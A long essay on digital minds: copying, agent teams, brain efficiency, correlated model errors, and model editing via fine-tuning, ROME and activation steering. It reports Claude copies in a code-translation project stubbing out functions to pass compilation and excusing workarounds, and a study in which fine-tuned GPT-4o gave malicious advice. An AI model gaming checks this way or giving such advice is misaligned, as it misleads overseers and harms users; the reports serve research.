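The extra software has not attracted many extra users either. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps might be poor, or people might need more time to find them, and the data don't show which.

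This is the strongest evidence that bottlenecks matter in practice, but it has limits. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison depends on how well the matching worked. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, because a program can be long without being useful. Some of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 may therefore come from padding. Most importantly, people still reviewed the code. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the benefit depends on whether AI also eases the later stages. If agents could review code as reliably as people do, the present bottleneck would disappear, and we can't tell from the 30% figure how tight the next one would be.

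Research might be hard to speed up even with no people involved. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts its argument by comparing research with factory production. Twice as many factories can make twice as many cars, and a second identical car is as useful as the first, but twice as many researchers might make the same discovery twice, and the second discovery would be worth almost nothing. A large population of copies would therefore need ways to divide research into different pieces and combine the results.

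Some problems may be hard for any mind. In a passage that Smith quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance plays a large part in events such as elections, and that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone can. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better. Chaotic systems such as the weather have a related limit. If a small error in measuring today's conditions doubles every day, measuring them a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days, and thinking faster doesn't extend it at all. How much these limits matter depends on how many important problems have them, and most problems in mathematics and programming do not.

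### Minds that people can copy but not improve

The objections so far would hold even if engineers could improve a digital mind at will. Sotala reports two reasons to doubt that they could. Richard Loosemore argued in 2007 that there may be no way to derive the behaviour of a whole mind from the rules its parts follow. An engineer might then know exactly what every neuron or unit does but not which ones to change to make the mind better at physics. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár raised the possibility in 2010 that intelligence is a collection of special tricks, in which case each improvement might help with one kind of problem but not others.

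If Loosemore is right, self-improvement would be slower but still possible, since experimenters could build many slightly different minds and keep whichever worked best. Farmers improved crops and livestock in much this way before anyone knew about genes. Trial and error is much weaker than design, though, because it finds changes close to what already exists and works only as fast as someone can test the results. Engineers can already overwrite any weight in a language model, but the dispute is about whether they can predict what the change will do.

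The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to transform the economy through copying alone, while remaining hard to modify. These expectations are consistent because copying a mind requires no theory of how it works. Sotala summarises the economic argument. Suppose that a human accountant earns $40 an hour and that the hardware for an uploaded accountant costs $2 an hour. Owners can profit from another copy at any wage above $2, so they keep making copies until the wage falls to about that level. They mostly copy whichever upload will do the job for the least. Each upload would be poor, but together they would control a great deal of wealth, and Hanson imagines billions of them packed into the space of one skyscraper.

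Copying could replace some kinds of editing. Sotala describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to save an upload when it is rested and keen to work, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved state. This would keep a workforce rested without anyone needing to understand tiredness. But each restart would erase what the upload had learned since it was saved, so the method suits routine work better than research.

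Hanson doubts recursive self-improvement but still expects enormous changes. His position depends on how well the copies work together, however. Sotala points out that uploads might co-operate no better than people do, in which case having many cheap competitors could put each of them at a disadvantage.

### How close the brain is to physical limits

The remaining objection is that speed may be the wrong way to compare the hardware. In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo estimates that a neuron can perform at most about 1,000 basic operations per second, compared with 10 billion for a personal computer. Neural signals are also noisy, accurate to about one part in 100 at best. Yet the brain performs difficult tasks using about a tenth of the power a personal computer uses.

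Luo's explanation is that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons in parallel. A typical neuron receives signals from about 1,000 others, and averaging can remove much of their noise. If *n* neurons carry the same information with independent errors of size *σ*, the error of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If 100 neurons are each accurate to one part in 100, their average is accurate to one part in 1,000. The brain can therefore get results more precise than those of its individual neurons.

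Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, argued in 2022 that the brain is already close to the physical limits on the efficiency of conventional computing. Much of his argument concerns the energy needed to move data. If memory is laid out on a flat surface, quadrupling it doubles the average distance to a stored item, and signals use more energy the further they travel. A processor uses this energy every time it fetches a number from distant memory. The brain avoids most of this energy use by storing what it has learned in the synapses that do the computing. If Cannell is right, engineers have little room to build something much more efficient than a brain, and a speed explosion would run short of power.

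The brain runs on about 20 watts. NVIDIA rates the H100, an AI chip from 2022, at up to 700 watts, enough for 35 brains. Thirty of these chips running one large model would draw up to 21 kilowatts, as much as 1,050 brains. But the chips can serve many users at once, and if they handled 1,050 conversations at a time, each conversation would use as much power as one brain. A fair comparison would also have to account for how much thinking goes into a conversation, which nobody can yet measure in the same units for brains and chips.

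Critics of Cannell doubt that the brain is so near the limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses. If each passed on one signal per second and together they used all of the brain's 20 watts, each signal would take 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, roughly 70 million times the minimum. Cannell can answer that passing on a signal involves much more than erasing a bit, because the signal has to travel along a fibre and arrive reliably. The dispute is then about how much energy those tasks require, which the minimum for erasing a bit can't settle.

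Another criticism is that the brain may be efficient only at the methods that slow neurons allow. A computer that has to find the sine of an angle in two steps only has time to look it up, which requires an enormous table. With 200 steps, it can calculate the sine using almost no memory. Neurons are too slow to run a method of thinking that takes thousands of quick steps in a row, so evolution could not have found such a method, however little energy it used. Whether such methods exist for planning or reasoning is an open question.

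Even if Cannell is entirely right, his argument limits some advantages much more than others. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a digital mind as efficient as a brain would use about five cents of electricity a day, so energy would hardly limit copying. Running that mind a thousand times faster would take 20 kilowatts, or about $48 a day. Power becomes a serious limit only at billions of copies or extreme speeds. Hinton agrees that brains use less energy, but still expects digital minds to outperform them wherever there is enough energy.

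### Where the two sides part

Everyone in this debate agrees that people can copy software, but they disagree about what the copies add. A million copies could be worth far more than a large company if they can divide up hard problems and catch each other's errors, but they would be worth much less if they mostly repeat the same work and mistakes.

The ability to edit a mind deliberately matters most for recursive self-improvement. Hanson's economy of copies doesn't require editing, but adding new mental modules requires knowing what to change and what else the change will affect.

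The advantage in communication is harder to judge, because slow speech is only one possible reason large groups of people work badly together. Yudkowsky and Smith attribute the problem to the low bandwidth between brains, while Chollet expects a mind with smarter parts to have more trouble coordinating them. Faster links would help a great deal if bandwidth is the cause, but hardly at all if the work itself is hard to divide.

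A brain can return a tennis serve within a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for only a short chain of slow neural steps. Perhaps most thought also works by recognising patterns in parallel. But if hard reasoning needs long chains of dependent steps, a machine with greater serial depth could do things that no number of people working in parallel could.

The two sides also disagree about how much size helps. Sotala expects bigger machines to be more intelligent, by analogy with bigger brains, while Chollet thinks human intelligence is already close to the limit.

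## What many copies of one mind can do that one cannot

A company can run a second instance of a language model by loading the same weights onto more chips. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file is a terabyte. A link that carries 10 gigabytes per second delivers it in 100 seconds. A person takes two or three decades to become a productive worker, which is millions of times longer.

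Replacing a digital mind is just as quick. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner could delete one and immediately run the newest version, fully mature, on the same hardware, while human parents wait nine months for a newborn. A digital population could go through as much growth and turnover in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

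### How many copies a training cluster can run

The cluster of chips that trained a model can run it afterwards, and a rough calculation gives the number of copies. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with *N* weights uses about 2*N* operations per token. Training adds backpropagation, which takes about another 4*N*. That makes 6*N* operations per token, or 6*ND* for a training text of *D* tokens. If training took *T* seconds, the cluster performed 6*ND*/*T* operations per second. A copy that writes *s* tokens per second needs 2*Ns*, so the number of copies the cluster can run is

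$$\frac{6ND/T}{2Ns}=\frac{3D}{Ts}$$

The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it both grow in proportion to its size, so size cancels out of the formula. For a model that trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, the formula gives about 580,000 copies running at 10 tokens per second each. That speed is about 450 words a minute, roughly three times as fast as people talk. If each copy ran ten times faster, the cluster could run about 58,000 copies.

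Chips usually do less arithmetic per second when running copies than in training, but the calculation assumes the rate is the same. In training, a chip processes long stretches of text at once. A copy writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which leaves its arithmetic circuits idle. Operators reduce the idle time by running many copies in step, so that one fetch serves all of them. If the chips still did only a quarter as much arithmetic per second as in training, the 580,000 copies would fall to 145,000. The formula also leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer, and the memory each copy needs for its intermediate results, so it gives an order of magnitude at best.

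### Many attempts at one problem

Extra copies are easiest to use when each can attempt the whole problem separately. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When *p* is 1%, a single copy nearly always fails, but 250 copies have a 92% chance of at least one success.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this on faults in real software in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). With one attempt at each fault, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them, though newer models fix far more. With 250 attempts it fixed 56%, counting a fault as fixed if at least one attempt passed the tests. If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on every attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Its chance on many of the remaining 44% must have been close to zero,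 so extra copies of the same model would have added little on those faults.

The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Software tests do this cheaply, and so do programs that check formal proofs. Most checkers make mistakes, though, and their mistakes matter more when successes are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction *q* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

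$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

If *p* is 1% and the checker accepts one in 20 wrong answers, only 17% of the accepted answers are correct, and adding copies does not raise that share. For the share to exceed 90%, the checker can accept no more than about one in 900 wrong answers.

Another copy of a model is always available to check its work, but the copy may make the same mistakes. In a similar test, reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge, grading other models' multiple-choice answers by whether they matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer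 to a question it got wrong.

### When copies make the same mistakes

Some questions have no reliable checker, such as whether a company will still exist in ten years. Averaging many judgements can still help, as it does with noisy neurons, but the formula for neurons assumed independent errors. If the errors of any two copies instead have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then *n* copies are worth only as much as

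$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are worth 5.3 independent judgements, 100 copies are worth 9.2, and 580,000 copies are worth just under 10. The value can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so with a correlation of 0.5 no number of copies is worth more than two.

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share every false belief they learned in training. They differ only in their random choices of tokens and in what people give them to read. Using models from different companies should only partly help, because Kim, Garg and colleagues found that these also share many errors. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard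 with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Many multiple-choice questions include a wrong option that tempts almost everybody, so people who get them wrong would also agree more often than if they had chosen at random. These results are therefore good evidence against treating two models' answers as independent, but no evidence that models share more errors than people do. Two copies of one model have even more in common than two different models.

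The same researchers simulated a job market to show how much this can matter. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some agreement is desirable, since a weak applicant should do badly at every firm. But when one firm's model misjudges an applicant, the next firm's model will often make the same mistake.

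Copies may also keep having the same ideas, which would waste effort in any search for new ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses to each from every model they tested, using settings that leave the choice of tokens fairly random. They measured how similar two responses were by converting each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with a score near 1 for a very close match. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

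Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score high on similarity even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Nobody in this dispute has measured how similar the answers of 50 people would be.

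Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, and other images included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Among responses that settled on a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Changing the wording of the request reliably increased the variety. Someone with many copies can therefore get more ideas by giving each a different instruction, but this won't remove a false belief that they all share.

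An operator could use a small trial to find out whether more copies are worth paying for. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after the finding that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard as the group grows, proposes a scaling law that predicts how many agents in a larger team contribute independent evidence. The law has two parameters, which can be estimated from a small pilot. When one of them, *β*, is near zero, the number of agents contributing independent evidence has a hard ceiling, much like the 1/*ρ* limit, but when *β* is above zero, each increase in team size still adds something.

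### Dividing one job among copies

Copies can also split a job, which Amdahl's law limits. If one per cent of the work is serial, 580,000 copies can finish it at most 100 times as fast as a single copy. The law assumes that dividing the work costs nothing. Suppose instead that each copy adds a small amount of time *c* for messages and for merging results, as a fraction of the time one copy would need alone. The speed-up is then

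$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n+cn}$$

If 99% of a job can run in parallel, and each copy adds overhead equal to 0.01% of the time one copy would need for the whole job, then 100 copies finish 33 times as fast as one copy, but 1,000 copies finish only 9 times as fast. The 0.01% figure is invented, but whenever overhead grows in proportion to the number of copies, there is a team size beyond which adding copies slows the work down.

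Experiments on teams of AI agents have found benefits and losses of this kind. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the members worked without contact and a program combined their results. In centralised teams, a lead agent assigned tasks and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the members discussed the work with each other. Hybrid teams had both a leader and some discussion. The study tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task, and kept the comparison fair by giving a team the same total number of steps as a single agent.

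| Type of task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks suited teams because several agents could look into different sources at the same time, while a single agent had to go through them one by one. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to make the wall. Looking up the recipe took an instant and every agent could see the supplies, so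 these jobs didn't need separate agents, and the team used up its steps on messages.

Team members also passed on each other's mistakes, especially where nobody checked them. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that failures of co-ordination multiplied wasted work by 17.2 in independent teams and by 4.4 in centralised ones. The effect on results was much smaller. Teams failed at about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for the stronger models of 2026, there will be many tasks where teams used to help but no longer do. But the study's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, and two of the six task types had just 20 tasks per combination.

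There is also a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from everything a single agent can read, *C*, and the messages *M* that team members write from it. Let *Y* be the correct answer. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

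where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any that the full text lacked. Anyone who could answer from the messages could therefore do just as well from the full text, by writing the messages first. The theorem describes an ideal reader, however. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and then a team that divides up the reading might find more.

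To test this, Tran and Kiela gave four models questions that require several linked facts. Teams and single agents had the same total number of tokens for reasoning. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, a single agent averaged 29% and a pair of debating agents 37%. With 500 tokens, the single agent reached 39% and the debaters 38%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) goes further, concluding that anyone who proposes a team of agents to serve users bears the burden of proof.

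The main attraction of copying is that an owner can spend a much larger budget at once. Comparing a team with a single agent on equal budgets leaves this out, though it is the right test for an engineer who has a fixed amount to spend. A single agent that writes 10 tokens per second can't use a million tokens in an hour, even if it would use them more efficiently than a team would. Where speed matters more than cost, a team may be worth having even if it wastes half its work.

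### Sixty-four copies and half a million lines of code

A programming project from May 2026 gives an idea of what a larger team can do under good conditions. Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. It had recurring memory errors, so its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated it in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result looking good, but others can check some of it. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which is evidence that the new version is in everyday use.

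Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other, and Claude wrote the decisions down in a guide for all the copies. After a trial on three files, he set the copies to work on all 1,448. He organised the project as about 50 automated workflows, most of them loops in which one copy wrote code, two others checked it for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once in four separate folders.

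The copies wrote about 800,000 lines of code on the first day, but none of it worked yet. They spent most of the remaining time getting it to run. Combining the parts revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves by section of the program. Then they worked through the failures in Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Each stage depended on the one before, but the copies could do most of the work within a stage in parallel.

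The project suited copying unusually well. The old program defined nearly everything the new one should do, the work divided easily into files, and tests could show whether the translation worked. But the tests didn't catch every fault. Sumner counts 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all of which his team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran a check, but Rust left the matching check out of the released program, along with a step that the program needed. Reviewers with the same weights as the writer may be especially likely to miss such a fault, though nobody tested whether human reviewers would have caught more.

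Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or some 6,000 hours of work. Sixty-four copies running without a break for 11 days would have worked almost 17,000 hours. On these figures, each copy did in an hour what an engineer would have done in about 20 minutes. The project still finished about 33 times sooner because there were so many copies and they worked around the clock. Each copy may have done better than this, since 64 was the peak number of copies, but the estimate for the engineers is a guess. The copies' work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

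The project's records also help check how many copies a training cluster can run. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, about 11 per second each if all 64 ran throughout. They also read 5.9 billion tokens of new text, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. With this mix of reading and writing, the cluster in the earlier example could run about 53,000 copies instead of 580,000. That is still more than 800 times the size of Sumner's team, and few jobs can be divided into that many parts for copies to do separately.

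### Whether copies share a purpose

In the excerpt at AI Impacts, Bostrom defines a copy clan as a group of near-identical programs that share a goal, so its members have no conflicts of purpose by definition. But copying a mind may not produce a shared goal. Copies would share a goal that concerned the world, such as curing a disease. If a person who wanted to keep their own house and job were uploaded and copied, however, each copy would want the same house and job, so their goals would conflict.

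In a 2010 paper that Sotala summarises, Carl Shulman considered how uploads might get around this. An upload might come to accept its own deletion as long as other copies of it survive. Copies with this attitude could make large sacrifices for the group, which Shulman calls a superorganism, and they might use psychological techniques to strengthen their bond. The proposal depends on finding or shaping a person who will still hold this attitude when their own deletion is due. The copies would share the attitude at first, but they would then have different experiences, and some might change their minds.

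Designers could try to build an AI system without self-interest, but two copies with identical weights could still pursue different aims, because what a language model does also depends on its instructions and the other text it is given. Sumner made use of this in the Bun project. He believes that a copy that has written some code is biased towards getting it accepted, so he had other copies of the same model review the code. He gave them only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. They found serious errors, including one that would have made the program release the same piece of memory twice.

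Copies with the same goal can still get in each other's way. About two minutes after Sumner started the copies on all the files, one of them ran a command that set aside unsaved changes in the shared folder. A second copy brought changes back, and another ran a command that discards them. None had any reason to harm the project, but each acted without knowing what the others were doing. Sumner had to ban those commands before the work could continue.

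Studies of agent teams describe similar problems. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways such teams fail, and that other researchers found the agents' understanding of the situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Sharing a goal doesn't correct an outdated understanding. Averaging the copies' weights to combine what they learn wouldn't solve this either, because that method works during training and these copies were in use.

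Digital minds can adopt a new rule faster than humans can. When told to make the code compile, some of Sumner's copies replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which satisfied the instruction but left the program useless. Others wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

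## Whether a digital mind can be edited on purpose

Editing a digital mind means changing its weights, the numbers it runs on. Sumner instead changed how his copies behaved by giving them a rule in words, as he could have done with human staff. The rule didn't change their weights, so a fresh copy that never saw it might have written empty functions again.

Overwriting a weight is easy, but the weights have no labels, so someone who changes one of a trillion has no idea what the change will do. To edit a mind deliberately, an engineer has to predict how a change will affect its behaviour, including behaviour the engineer meant to leave alone. Loosemore's doubts about improving minds concern this kind of prediction.

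### Fine-tuning and task vectors

The most common edit is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples of the behaviour an engineer wants. The engineer chooses the examples, and backpropagation computes how to change the weights, so nobody has to know which weights matter.

Engineers often leave the original weights fixed and train a small correction to add to them, so deleting the correction undoes the edit completely. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, a table of weights, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. An engineer can train two thin matrices, one 1,000 by 32 and the other 32 by 1,000, and add their product to the original. This rank-32 correction takes only 64,000 numbers to store, compared with a million for the full matrix.

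Engineers can also do arithmetic with the changes that fine-tuning makes. If *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the list of a model's original weights and *θ*<sub>1</sub> the list after fine-tuning on some task, the difference between them is a task vector, *τ*:

$$\tau=\theta_1-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda\tau$$

The number *λ* sets how much of the change to apply. If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.06. Adding half of the vector gives 0.53, and subtracting all of it gives 0.44. Subtraction is meant to remove a behaviour. To make a model less abusive, an engineer could fine-tune a copy on abusive text, work out the task vector and subtract it from the original. This assumes that if adding the vector produces more of a behaviour, subtracting it will produce less.

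*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) tests subtraction by lowering a model's accuracy on a target task as far as possible while keeping at least 95% of its performance on a control task. A model can pass this test despite losing skills that the control task doesn't involve.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) reports that adding several task vectors gives one model several skills, and that the combined model sometimes does better than models fine-tuned on a single task. But two tasks can require opposite changes to the same weight. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) concludes that current ways of combining task vectors do not yet reach the method's full potential, a merged model about as good at each task as a model specialized for it. Such conflicts could also affect attempts to merge what separate copies have learned.

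### Rewriting a single fact

Some edits are meant to change a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the tower and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes during a forward pass. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent the tower's name, which made "Seattle" less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations at one place to see whether the right answer came back.

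Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations in one middle layer, only at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Attention, which moves information between tokens, contributed much less there.

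Meng and colleagues used this finding to build ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an editing method that treats one matrix *W* in the feed-forward part of the model as a memory. When the model processes a subject's name, the matrix receives a list of numbers called the key, *k*, and turns it into another list, the value *Wk*, which carries the information the model retrieves about the subject.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs the tower's key, *k*<sub>∗</sub>, and a new value, *v*<sub>∗</sub>, that will make the model answer "Paris". It finds the key by averaging over 50 short random texts followed by the tower's name. It finds the value by adjusting a list of numbers step by step until "Paris" becomes probable, while keeping the model's general description of the tower about the same. Then it replaces *W* with

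$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

- *v*<sub>∗</sub> − *Wk*<sub>∗</sub> is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now.
- *C* records which patterns are common among keys in general, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying *k*<sub>∗</sub> by its inverse, *C*<sup>−1</sup>, gives less weight to patterns that many subjects share.
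- The *T* turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying this row by any key gives a single number that measures how well that key matches the tower's.
- The bottom of the fraction scales the match so that the tower's own key scores exactly 1.

The tower's key therefore gets the whole correction, and its value becomes *v*<sub>∗</sub>. Other keys get a share that depends on their match. In a simplified case where keys have two numbers and *C* has no effect, let the tower's key be (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) has a match of 0 and doesn't change. A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) has a match of 0.6, so its value shifts by 60% of the tower's correction.

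"Rank-one" means the correction is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million entries, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify the change. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this simple structure may help an investigator identify the edited layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements and compared it with fine-tuning a single layer. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the true one. The last column covers similar subjects whose true answer should not change, such as other sights in Seattle.

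| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME changed the target fact about as reliably as fine-tuning did and disturbed neighbouring facts far less. This is good evidence that knowing something about where a model recalls facts makes edits more precise. ROME did make the style slightly worse, as 15 volunteers tended to find its models' text less fluent than text from models fine-tuned with the limit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) has since applied the same formula to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

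Changing a fact is easier than changing everything that follows from it. ROME's edits work in one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs a separate edit before it will name the tower when asked for a Paris landmark. It would probably still include the tower in a tour of Seattle, because the edit changes only what the model retrieves when it processes the tower's name. When an edit does affect related facts, the model may generate false details. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as a colleague of the surgeon Joseph Lister and the inventor of the first vaccine.

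The formula also explains why one edit can damage another. Suppose an editor has already moved the tower, whose key is (1, 0), and now edits a subject whose key is (0.6, 0.8). The match between the two keys is 0.6, so 60% of the new correction also applies to the tower and may spoil the first edit. Real keys are much longer and most pairs overlap less, but over thousands of edits many small overlaps could add up and distort facts that nobody meant to change. Meng and colleagues intended ROME for studying how models store knowledge, one fact at a time, and later developed a successor that inserts many facts together. With a joint edit, the editor can look for one correction that suits all the new facts, so that later ones don't overwrite earlier ones.

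### Steering a model while it runs

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations during each forward pass. To find out which change to make, researchers run the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour, such as being concise, and on prompts that suppress it. They average the activations in each case and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, *v*, that they can add to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

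$$h'=h+\alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. The factor *n̄* adjusts for differences in activation size between layers. When the direction represents a character trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter, researchers call it a persona vector.

Steering is easy to adjust and to switch off, but it often changes behaviours other than the intended one. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer 67 behaviours in three models, and 47 to 52 of them responded reliably, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour. A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in a random direction changed scores by about 0.007 points.

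Some side effects are hard to guess from the behaviours' names. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it more likely to admit uncertainty, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in effects. Ong and colleagues used this kind of regularity to predict whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken the other behaviour. They estimated how a change would travel through the layers, and their predictions were right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. This suggests they partly understood the model, but not well enough to rely on their predictions without testing.

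*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) recounts that early enthusiasm for steering has faded because its effect varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer. In experiments described in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the same steering vector worked strongly on some prompts, did nothing on others, and had the opposite of the intended effect on a few. Moderate steering lowers scores on a standard test of general knowledge by only a couple of percentage points, but strong steering makes the model's text worse.

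Written instructions remain hard to beat as a way to change a model's behavior. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small models from Google. No form of activation steering produced more of the target concept than a well-written instruction without also causing more side effects overall. This weakens the case for steering as a structural advantage, since people can follow instructions too. Steering still lets an engineer adjust the strength of a change more finely than instructions do, and it might work on a model that refuses instructions.

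### When a narrow edit spreads

Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to its target. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves and arguments for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

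Most of the model's answers were still harmless. About 20% were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the figure was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance.

A team at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also made models malicious in general (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

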